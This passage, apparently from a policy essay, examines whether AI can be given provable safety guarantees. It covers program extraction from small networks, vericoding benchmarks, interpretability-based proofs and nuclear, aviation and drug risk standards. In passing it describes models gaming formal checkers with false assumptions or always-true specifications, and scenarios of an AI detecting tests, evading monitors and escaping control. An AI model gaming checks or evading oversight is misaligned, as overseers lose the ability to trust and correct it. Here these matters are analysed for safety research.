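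The case is much stronger for secure software. Besides seL4, Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which she says established that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. Both efforts took a great deal of skilled labour, so proofs that took less work would help directly. Ammann would extend formal methods to power grids, water supplies and supply chains, which scientists understand well and which don't behave chaotically. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

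Ammann hopes that many such narrow applications would add up to something fairly general. The commenter who asked about psychology wanted to know what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people limited powerful AI to tasks where they could formally verify the answer and its uniqueness. Ammann's post lists promising industries but gives no estimate of their share.

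## MIT research on turning neural networks into checkable programs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose training a neural network on a task, finding the algorithm it has learned, rewriting that algorithm as ordinary code, and proving that the code meets a specification. The code would then replace the network, and it could differ slightly from the network as long as the proof succeeded.

In February 2024, Tegmark and nine co-authors at MIT and Harvard tried turning very small neural networks into checkable programs. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes their program synthesis method, MIPS, which automatically produces a program from a trained network. MIPS does everything except the proof, which the researchers wrote by hand for one program. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped fund the work. The experiment remains a clear example of the whole route from training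 to proof.

### Reading an algorithm out of a network

MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a short list of numbers as a memory. At step $i$ the network computes

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the new input, $h_i$ is the memory (usually called the hidden state) and $y_i$ is the output. The functions $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks.

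MIPS first searches for the smallest network that answers 65,536 test examples without a mistake. The weights of this network still look random, partly because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, multiplying the hidden state (the network's memory) by an invertible matrix $A$ and adjusting the weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. MIPS therefore chooses an equivalent version in which the parts of the memory interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

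The memory still consists of continuous numbers, but a program needs discrete variables. When the researchers trained a network to add binary numbers and recorded 10,000 hidden states, the states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling them 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For networks that store integers, MIPS looks for regular spacing. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form $1.5k + 0.2$, with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

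Once the variables are discrete, $f$ and $g$ are just lookup tables, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce them. For binary addition it found

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+c+d>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ and $d$ are the next digits of the two numbers, $b$ is the carry from the previous step, $a'$ is the digit to output and $b'$ is the new carry. The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the addition method taught in school, but in base two, and the network learned it from examples alone.

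Other programs are correct but strange. The one that computes a running total starts a counter at 884, subtracts every number it reads, and outputs 884 minus the counter. A person can work out in a minute why this is correct, which isn't possible with most neural networks.

### 32 tasks out of 62

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, such as adding the last few numbers in a list or checking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not, and neither solved the other 19.

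The comparison doesn't show that MIPS is better than GPT-4 Turbo at writing programs. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts per task and was given one pair of ten-number lists each time, while the networks that MIPS turned into programs were trained on tens of millions of examples. Michaud and colleagues also left out tasks that their networks failed to learn. They acknowledge that language models can write far more complicated programs, and claim only that the two methods complement each other.

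MIPS's failures are probably more informative than its successes. It could not extract a program for finding the largest number seen so far, although a network whose memory held a single number had learned the task perfectly. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases the network calculated with continuous quantities and never formed clusters.

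Size is another obstacle. None of the 32 successes needed to keep more than seven numbers in memory, whereas GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, uses 768 for each word or word fragment it processes. The search over labels also grows quickly, from 24 labellings for two bits to $16!$, or about 21 trillion, for four. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), calls MIPS a proof of concept, which seems right.

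For the final step, Michaud and colleagues translated the binary adder by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and added the intermediate claims about the carry that the prover needed. Dafny then confirmed that the program agrees with ordinary addition. They say this covers "any binary numbers", but their theorem applies only to numbers of exactly ten digits. A laptop could test all of those pairs, about a million ($2^{20}$), in seconds. With 64 digits there would be $2^{128}$ pairs, too many to test, so a proof would be the only option.

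So all four steps of the 2023 plan have worked together at least once, on a problem that people had already solved. That justifies more research into extraction, but it gives a legislator no reason to think that developers could do the same with a commercial model.

### Programs from transformers

MIPS decodes recurrent networks, but today's language models are transformers, which have a different architecture. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extended program extraction to small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. RASP is a family of programming languages for expressing what transformers compute. The researchers first rewrite the whole network as a RASP program, which is faithful but unwieldy. They then intervene on parts of the program to find a small piece that is enough to do the task. This often yields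 a simple program when the transformer has learned a rule that also works on inputs longer than those it saw in training.

Nobody seems to have done the same for a large language model. The closest attempt is *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, by Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), who worked at MIT but outside Tegmark's group. They studied attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on at each point in a text. They gave another AI model examples of each head's behaviour and had it write short Python programs to imitate the head. The overlap between the best program's predictions and the real attention pattern averaged 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B, a larger model.

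Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the models with the programs. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without significantly lowering scores on six multiple-choice tests. As a control, they deleted the same heads without replacing them. In GPT-2, the two methods gave almost the same scores until about half the heads were gone, so many of the replaced heads were doing little that the tests could detect. After that point, the models with programs scored higher.

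For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best match was a program written for a different head. The programs therefore seem to capture general patterns, such as attending to the first word, more than each head's specific function. They also leave the rest of the network unchanged. A program that matches 79% of one component's behaviour may help researchers understand the model, but it can't support a safety theorem about the model.

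### Vericoding, or skipping the network

If people can write down exactly what a program should do, they may not need to extract it from a neural network, because they can ask a language model to write the code and the proof together. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this *vericoding*, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes possibly buggy code from an informal description. The team came from MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation and again included Tegmark.

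One of their tasks is binary addition again. The model receives a specification saying that the result must consist of zeros and ones and that, for any valid $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{value}(\text{add}(u,v)) = \text{value}(u) + \text{value}(v).$$

The model has to supply the code for "add" and a proof that the equation always holds for numbers of any length. A checker either accepts the answer or returns error messages. If it returns errors, the model tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

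The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically once given suitable hints. Lean, which mathematicians also use, requires the author to write more of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues tested models on the tasks that passed quality checks, and reported separately on a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

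| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The paper's summary gives only the last column, which combines the successes of nine models. The rates for single models better indicate what one developer could do with one system. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its proofs must account for machine arithmetic, including the kind of overflow that opened the dangerous valve in the earlier example. Of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, including the adder, 48% were solved by at least one model in Dafny, but only 5% in Verus.

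Bursuc and colleagues also report that success at pure verification in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. The later figure again combines several models, and the best single model reached 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that grew partly out of the same evaluation, describes the test as fairly narrow. The model gets a finished program with some of its proof hints missing and has to restore them. The rise is still a large improvement on an unchanged set of problems.

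### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

The researchers inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. A second AI model had already screened the translations for this fault. In roughly a quarter of the sampled answers, the proof was valid but did not establish what the original task intended.

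Some model outputs also used shortcuts. If a program includes a false assumption, the checker will accept any conclusion. A model might also replace the specification with one that is always true. The researchers wrote software to block these tricks and found no others in their sample.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on classical algorithms and again found that some programs passed verification without doing what the task required. Excluding these programs lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny by about 15 percentage points. Its final rates were 40% in Dafny, 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean, even with fifteen rounds of repair. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds, scored 43%, 12% and 12% respectively.

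A specification can also leave out something that matters in use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI agent that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 programming-contest problems of medium difficulty. Only six of the 52 passed the contest's own tests. Of the other 46, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory, but none was shown to give a wrong answer. Converting the programs to Python for the tests probably accounts for some of the slowness, but the proofs did not require the programs to be fast.

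### How far this helps a regulator

Progress since then has been quick, though how quick depends on the benchmark. On VeriContest, a set of 946 contest problems in Rust published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems. When given both the code and the specification and asked only for the proof, it succeeded on 14%. In October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* cited these figures as its starting point and claimed, in its title, to have solved the benchmark with better verification tools. If the claim holds up, the 14% was due more to the limits of the tools than to those of the AI.

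Success rates for proofs in pure mathematics had risen even earlier. Ammann had noted a 63% success rate on miniF2F, and Bursuc and colleagues reported that the best system had reached 99.6% by August 2025.

This progress in automated proof is the best technical support for FLI's demand, but it applies to only one part of that demand. A regulator could reasonably ask for a proof of a small, critical program, such as the gateway that stops an agent from leaking data or the controller that restricts a DNA synthesiser to an approved list. AI is making such proofs easier to produce. However, most of the benchmark tasks can be solved in under a hundred lines of code, so the results don't show that AI can verify a large operating system.

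None of it makes the language model itself safer. Extraction would matter most for rules that nobody can enforce by inspecting one output at a time. Suppose a developer had to show that no secret phrase can make its coding assistant insert faulty code. A gateway can't check that, because the phrase may not have appeared yet. The developer would need a proof about the assistant, in a form that a prover can handle.

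### Does understanding a network shorten the proof?

Mechanistic interpretability may make it possible to prove something about a network without changing it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on a toy problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The paper is not really a product of Tegmark's programme. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation, funded the project, and nobody on the team worked on MIPS. Gross gave an MIT e-mail address, but the byline lists no institutions.

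Their networks, small transformers with a single layer, read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The team trained 151 of them, which were right 99.92% of the time on average. For each network $\mathcal{M}$ they wanted to prove a statement of the form

$$P(\mathcal{M}\text{ gives the right answer}) \ge b,$$

with every possible input equally likely. The obvious proof runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy but takes some 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

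Another proof needs less computation because it uses the structure of the network. The researchers showed that if a transformer this simple is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied inputs made from the same numbers. The proof then has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can reuse many intermediate results.

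The shortest proofs rely on how the network finds the maximum. Gross and colleagues found that it puts about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest inputs are 30 and 31, 31 gets about three quarters of the attention. These proofs calculate the effect of this mechanism and assume the worst case for everything else in the network.

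| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Using the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

Knowing which parts of the network barely change between inputs let the team raise the bound in the last row from 35% to 70%, with a proof of about the same length. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network, and the bounds were tighter when the researchers' account of the mechanism was closer to what the network did.

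The results look less encouraging as a quantitative safety guarantee. The networks' real error rate was 0.08%, but the second proof guarantees only that it is below 4.7%, and the third that it is below 30%. If a regulator set a limit of 1%, the average network's error rate would be less than a tenth of the limit, but of these three proofs only the exhaustive one could show that the network complied. Exhaustive proofs are infeasible for language models, because a prompt of just ten tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about $10^{47}$ possible forms.

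### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Gross and colleagues identify the main difficulty as noise that has no structure anyone understands. In a real network the small leftover errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they will. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up for which Gross is a corresponding author, writes the problem as a recursion. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, then

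$$\varepsilon_l \le K\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta,$$

where $K$ is the most by which a layer can magnify an existing error and $\delta$ is the new error it adds. Suppose $K$ is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.01. After thirty layers the bound is over ten million, even if the actual error is tiny, and a bound of that size guarantees nothing.

The follow-up is an attempt to remove another bottleneck, the need for people to write each proof by hand. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of many layers with a single set of features, and shows how to turn that description into a proof automatically. The resulting bounds are uninformative for the model as a whole, even though the main experiments use a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters. They are informative within a single layer of a certain type. The paper describes the method as "not yet practically applicable to large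 models".

Gross and colleagues suggest that later work might analyze a typical case instead of the worst case. This would produce a reasoned estimate rather than a proof. Some regulators might accept that estimate under a numerical standard, but it would not cover an adversary looking for the worst case.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a less ambitious but firmer result. Researchers often interpret a language model by training a simpler stand-in for part of it, whose active features have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far a stand-in can depart from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. They worry that an auditor would block a request because the active features concern growing a pathogen, but allow it after a slight rewording because the features then describe workplace culture.

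They reduced the provable gap by about 90% by training a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2 with the verifier in mind. Even so, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of its twenty strongest features under a change of synonyms, and their verifiers do not yet scale to a whole model. The stand-in is probably not the only reason for the weak guarantees, because GPT-2 itself changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

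## Nuclear, aviation and drug approval as models for AI safety guarantees

Nobody can yet prove much about a language model from its weights, so supporters of safety guarantees also point to industries that keep serious risks low by other means. In December 2025, Stuart Russell asked for proof that the annual risk of losing control is no more than one in a hundred million, a figure he called "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". His demand appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI companies for which he was one of eight graders.

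American regulators don't ask for anything so strict. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper (1997) gives the objective for reactor core damage as one in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. Russell's figure is 10,000 times stricter. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone outside the plant, so large releases of radioactive material may be a fairer comparison. The Commission once proposed studying a guideline of one in a million per year for these, which is still 100 times looser than Russell's figure. Its staff concluded that the guideline would be stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to serve, and it never became a rule.

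In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell took one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a meltdown and argued that the acceptable chance of extinction must be lower, between one in a hundred million and one in a billion. So the figure in the Index reflects his own judgement of how much worse extinction would be. His starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the American objective for core damage. The nearest official match is probably the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's objective of one in ten million a year for accidents that would kill a hundred or more people. But this is the level at which inspectors need not press for further improvements, and a new plant should at least meet a level of one in 100,000.

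It also matters whether a risk limit applies to each reactor or AI system, or to the whole industry. The United States has a little over 90 power reactors, and if each only just met the objective, the country should expect core damage about once a century. Russell's figure, applied to the AI industry as a whole, would allow one loss of control in a hundred million years.

None of this makes an annual chance of one in a hundred million an unreasonable goal. If losing control killed all eight billion people, that chance would still mean 80 expected deaths a year. The proof is the harder part of Russell's demand, and the industries he and others cite require companies to show quite different things.

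### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to estimate their risk from past accidents alone. Engineers instead use *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which breaks a rare accident into more common events, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of PRA's two main tools. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

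Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. When both fail, the staff restore power too late one time in ten. The estimated frequency of core damage by this route is

$$0.02 \times (0.02 \times 0.02) \times 0.1 = 8\times 10^{-7}\ \text{per year},$$

or less than once in a million years. These numbers are invented, but an engineer could defend real ones, because power cuts are common enough to count and operators have tested generators many thousands of times.

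The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If a flood or a bad batch of fuel disables both of them one time in a thousand, the estimate becomes

$$0.02 \times (0.0004 + 0.001) \times 0.1 = 2.8\times 10^{-6},$$

which is more than three times as high, and most of it now comes from the shared cause. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the emergency generators.

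American regulators have learned to be careful with estimates of total risk. In January 1979 the commission said it did not consider the 1975 study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable, after reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, in an accident that began with a stuck valve and got worse through operator error. The study's method gained standing as a result, because the study had drawn attention to accidents of roughly that kind.

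The numbers still have a limited role. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission policy paper, the safety goals are for general use and "not to make specific licensing decisions". According to the 1997 staff paper, staff had not attached confidence levels when they used the goals, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2000) was still debating whether to make the core-damage objective a fundamental goal. The agency also relies on fixed engineering rules and on *defence in depth*, several successive layers of protection, which it describes as a way to deal with uncertainty. Reactor regulation comes closer than drug approval to a quantitative safety guarantee, but reviewers use the numbers as guidance and can also refuse approval on other grounds.

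### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation sets a much lower limit on failure rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites 1988 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that failures which would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" must occur less than once per billion flight hours. The paper converts this to one event in 114,155 aircraft-years, which is correct only if the aircraft is always in flight.

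The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from accident records, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them caused by aircraft systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one accident in ten million hours. They then assumed about a hundred types of catastrophic failure and divided:

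$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}\ \text{per flight hour}.$$

The number therefore came from long experience of accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI, and Russell's figure would also be stricter. One in a hundred million per year is about one in 900 billion per hour, almost 900 times lower than the limit for a single type of aircraft failure.

To satisfy the FAA on hardware, a manufacturer has to meet both a quantitative bound on the probability of failure and a design rule that doesn't depend on any probability. Under the guidance, designers should assume that any single part of a system may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and make sure the aircraft survives.

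Software gets different treatment because it doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake fails whenever the circumstances that expose the mistake come up. DO-178C, the industry's software standard, warns that reaching a given level of software assurance does not justify assigning the program a failure rate. Instead, developers must follow a stricter process when failure would have worse consequences. For the most critical programs, they trace every requirement to the code, run tests that show each condition in a decision can affect the result, and have other people check much of the work. Safety is demonstrated through this process, and the billion-hour figure only determines how much work the developer must do.

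DO-333, a supplement on formal verification published in 2011, lets aviation software developers use mathematical proofs in place of some tests. Airbus had already done so for part of the A380's software. FLI's allies can fairly cite aviation as a regulated industry that accepts proofs. But such proofs only show that software meets its requirements, and people still have to decide whether those requirements are safe.

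Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program acted on readings from one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program was working as designed, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have helped. Boeing had badly underestimated the danger of this kind of malfunction. It rated the malfunction as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and so did not hold it to the limit of one failure per billion flight hours. Boeing's own employees had also done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

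### Drug approval without a universal limit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no single numerical risk limit for all drugs. In Phase 1, a company tests a new drug on a small group, usually 20 to 80 people, mainly to study side effects and dosage. Phase 2 usually involves up to several hundred patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand and gives the agency most of its evidence about benefits and risks. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so the burden of proof is on the company throughout.

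Since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster, companies have had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The FDA has usually read this as requiring two trials, though it can accept one trial with confirming evidence.

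This test concerns effectiveness, which people who want an FDA for AI sometimes overlook. For safety, the law requires adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, and the agency then weighs the risks against the benefits. It might approve a cancer drug that kills one patient in a hundred if the disease would otherwise kill fifty, but it would never approve a headache pill with the same death rate. Drug approval therefore belongs under demonstrated safety, even though the reviewers look at many statistics.

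Drug approval is attractive as a model for AI partly because a trial can succeed without anyone understanding how the drug works. Patients are also roughly independent of one another, so each one provides separate evidence. But a trial of a few thousand people can miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the risk could still be about one in a thousand. At that rate, ten million later users could suffer 10,000 cases.

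The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck, its manufacturer, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Monitoring after approval is meant to catch such cases. It can work when harm builds up patient by patient and the company can stop selling the product, but it would be much less useful if the first serious case were an AI system that nobody could shut down.

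| Case | Numerical limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's demand | 1 in 100 million per year | Proof of the bound |
| American reactors | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage (an objective) | Risk calculation, fixed rules and layers of protection |
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure | Hardware failure rates, design rules and a controlled software process |
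| New drugs | None for all drugs | Controlled trials and expert judgement of benefits and risks |

### Three hundred million years without a failure

Could an AI company establish Russell's figure by running its systems and waiting? The answer comes from the $3/n$ rule used earlier for data leaks, which has a short derivation. If each system-year carries the same independent probability $p$ of losing control, the probability of $n$ years without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

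$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For Russell's $10^{-8}$, this gives the 300 million failure-free system-years mentioned earlier.

That is less absurd for software than for reactors, because a company could run 300 million copies of a model and finish in a year. But the copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Statisticians have a rough correction for observations that tend to agree with each other:

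$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 300 million copies are worth about 100 independent ones, and the upper bound on the annual risk is 3%.

The evidence could be even weaker. Suppose a model would try to escape human control only if it found a way to disable its monitoring, and no copy has found one so far. A year without incident was then certain whether or not the model has this flaw, so it provides no evidence about the flaw. Running more copies under the same conditions wouldn't help.

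Aerospace engineers faced much of this problem decades ago. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets a limit like one failure in a billion hours. Hardware engineers reach such numbers through redundancy. If a unit fails in a given hour with probability $10^{-5}$, two independent units both fail with probability $10^{-10}$. But two copies of the same program make the same mistake when given the same input. Versions written by separate teams may help, but Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers can't assume these versions fail independently, and that checking this would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

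Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini got to a similar place by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident an observer should be after a long run without failures. If the observer starts out with almost no information about the failure rate, then after $t$ clean years the probability of $s$ more is about

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

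Ten years without a failure justify only 50% confidence that the next ten will also be free of failures. To put the chance of a failure in the next year at one in a hundred million, an observer would need a hundred million years without one, or strong evidence of another kind. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, including proofs and the quality of the development process, and did not think it could justify that much confidence.

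This is why engineers measure components and analyse the design. If a valve sticks once in a thousand attempts, they can estimate its failure rate by testing it several thousand times. They then estimate the tiny probability of failure for the whole plant by analysing how such failures combine. The reliability of that estimate depends on how good their list of failures is.

### Risk assessment for AI

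In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the nuclear method to AI. All four authors worked at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which has close links to FLI. One of them, CARMA's founder Richard Mallah, joined FLI in 2014 and is also its part-time Principal AI Safety Strategist, according to CARMA's *Our Team* page. The page also lists Anthony Aguirre, and they thank him in the paper for feedback. The work is best read as coming from FLI's circle, though Wisakanto and colleagues are unusually frank about its limits.

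They accept that fault trees don't transfer directly. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network can't be divided this way. Its behaviour also changes with fine-tuning and new releases, and a capable system could discover ways to fail that its designers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic "could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

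Their replacement for a parts list is a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, means of acting on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors invent scenarios that lead from the AI system to some harm. They consider what could happen because the system is very competent as well as because it makes mistakes. They then estimate the likelihood of each scenario step by step. The simplest version is

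$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

Suppose assessors estimate a one in ten chance that a model can evade its monitors, a one in a hundred chance that it does so if it can, and a one in a hundred chance that people then permanently lose control. The combined chance is one in 100,000. Russell's figure is a thousand times lower, so reaching it would require evidence that the risk is that much smaller. Red-team results can help estimate one of these probabilities, but there is no record of past losses of control from which to estimate the last one.

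Assessors choose from nine likelihood bands, from even odds down to less than one in a trillion, and six levels of severity, so they don't have to give exact probabilities. If team members disagree, they compare reasons and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified after discussion. A spreadsheet turns the results into a report card, whose headline figure is the highest risk level given to any scenario. That keeps the worst scenario visible, but the total risk can be higher. A hundred separate scenarios with a probability of one in 10,000 each would add up to about 1%. The figure also leaves out scenarios that nobody thought of.

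Wisakanto and colleagues say that the method "cannot guarantee safety", that its estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, and that estimates of events that have never happened are hard to validate. They defend it as better than vague talk of what is "plausible". A potential catastrophe can deserve action even if the estimate of its probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to estimate the risk, but it doesn't make the estimate a justified upper bound. Wisakanto and colleagues regard provable assurances as the most dependable kind.

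Murray and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, tie their estimates more closely to data. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate the damage without AI, then ask experts how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would change each factor. They then draw many random values from the experts' ranges to get a distribution of total damage. For example, if 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. An AI model that raised the success rate to 8% would add $30 million.

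Cybercrime suits this method because it already happens often. Murray and colleagues say the method should also apply to loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. An estimate of loss of control would have no baseline, and experts would have to supply almost everything in it.

Jackson and colleagues' review, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreement on the best way to model AI risk, even though the EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" methods. Most current models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification, a problem similar to that of the two generators. The number of possible correlations grows quickly, from ten pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. The review's caution is more persuasive because it compares two methods that some of its own authors developed. *Open Problems in Frontier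 AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise calls the field "nascent" compared with other safety-critical industries.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) moves away from failure rates and applies three methods from systems safety to an AI coding agent working inside a frontier company. These methods examine who controls what, and how that control could weaken even if no part breaks. They seem better suited to loss of control, but they don't produce the number Russell wants.

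### Adversaries and undefined harms

An AI model may recognise when it is being tested, which a pump can't do. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also raised this problem. It weakens the nuclear analogy more than the lack of component data does, because nuclear regulators don't put a probability on intelligent attackers either. The 1975 study left sabotage out of its estimates. American rules instead describe a type of attack, called the design-basis threat, and require plants to be capable of defending against it. An AI regulator could similarly specify what a hostile model might attempt and require safeguards that withstand it. That would be a demonstrated standard, perhaps with proofs for some of the safeguards, and it would depend on regulators not underestimating the model.

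Another difficulty is defining the accident. Core damage in a reactor has a physical definition, but definitions of AI loss of control vary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI-made changes in time to prevent serious harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term for a system that may operate durably beyond effective human control and cause irreversible consequences. A weekend-long loss of control could meet the first definition but not the second, so anyone setting a bound on the annual risk would have to specify which definition it covers.

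The second of these papers also proposes 13 measurable aspects of behaviour, grouped under misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and claims that they can help predict loss of control. Measuring them could give risk models better inputs. But the scores aren't frequencies, and nobody can calibrate them against real cases of loss of control until some have occurred.

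In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue against simply copying drug approval. They define *approval regulation* as a system in which a company must run a minimum of experiments and the government grants permission based at least partly on the results. They identify four ways in which this system fits frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, since a model can change with every new tool or round of training. The possible harms are deeply uncertain, while a drug trial needs countable outcomes. The risks may spread beyond the user, whereas a bad reaction to a drug usually affects only the patient. Responsibility is also divided among the many organisations that build, adapt and deploy AI. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject the idea altogether, and they think that experience with other forms of AI regulation and better testing methods could remove some of the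 obstacles.

Supporters partly agree. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, lists three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should pursue seriously before they apply such a system to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These approvals are encouraging for narrow products, but each device has a stated medical use, and a general-purpose model has no comparable stated use.

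### What the accident record can support

Critics can also point out that the model industries have had disasters. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, power reactors have had three major core-melt accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. The American objective of one per 10,000 reactor-years would imply two. The difference is little evidence that the objective is wrong, especially since Chernobyl's design would not have met American rules. Counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately makes the record look worse, but they failed from a shared cause.

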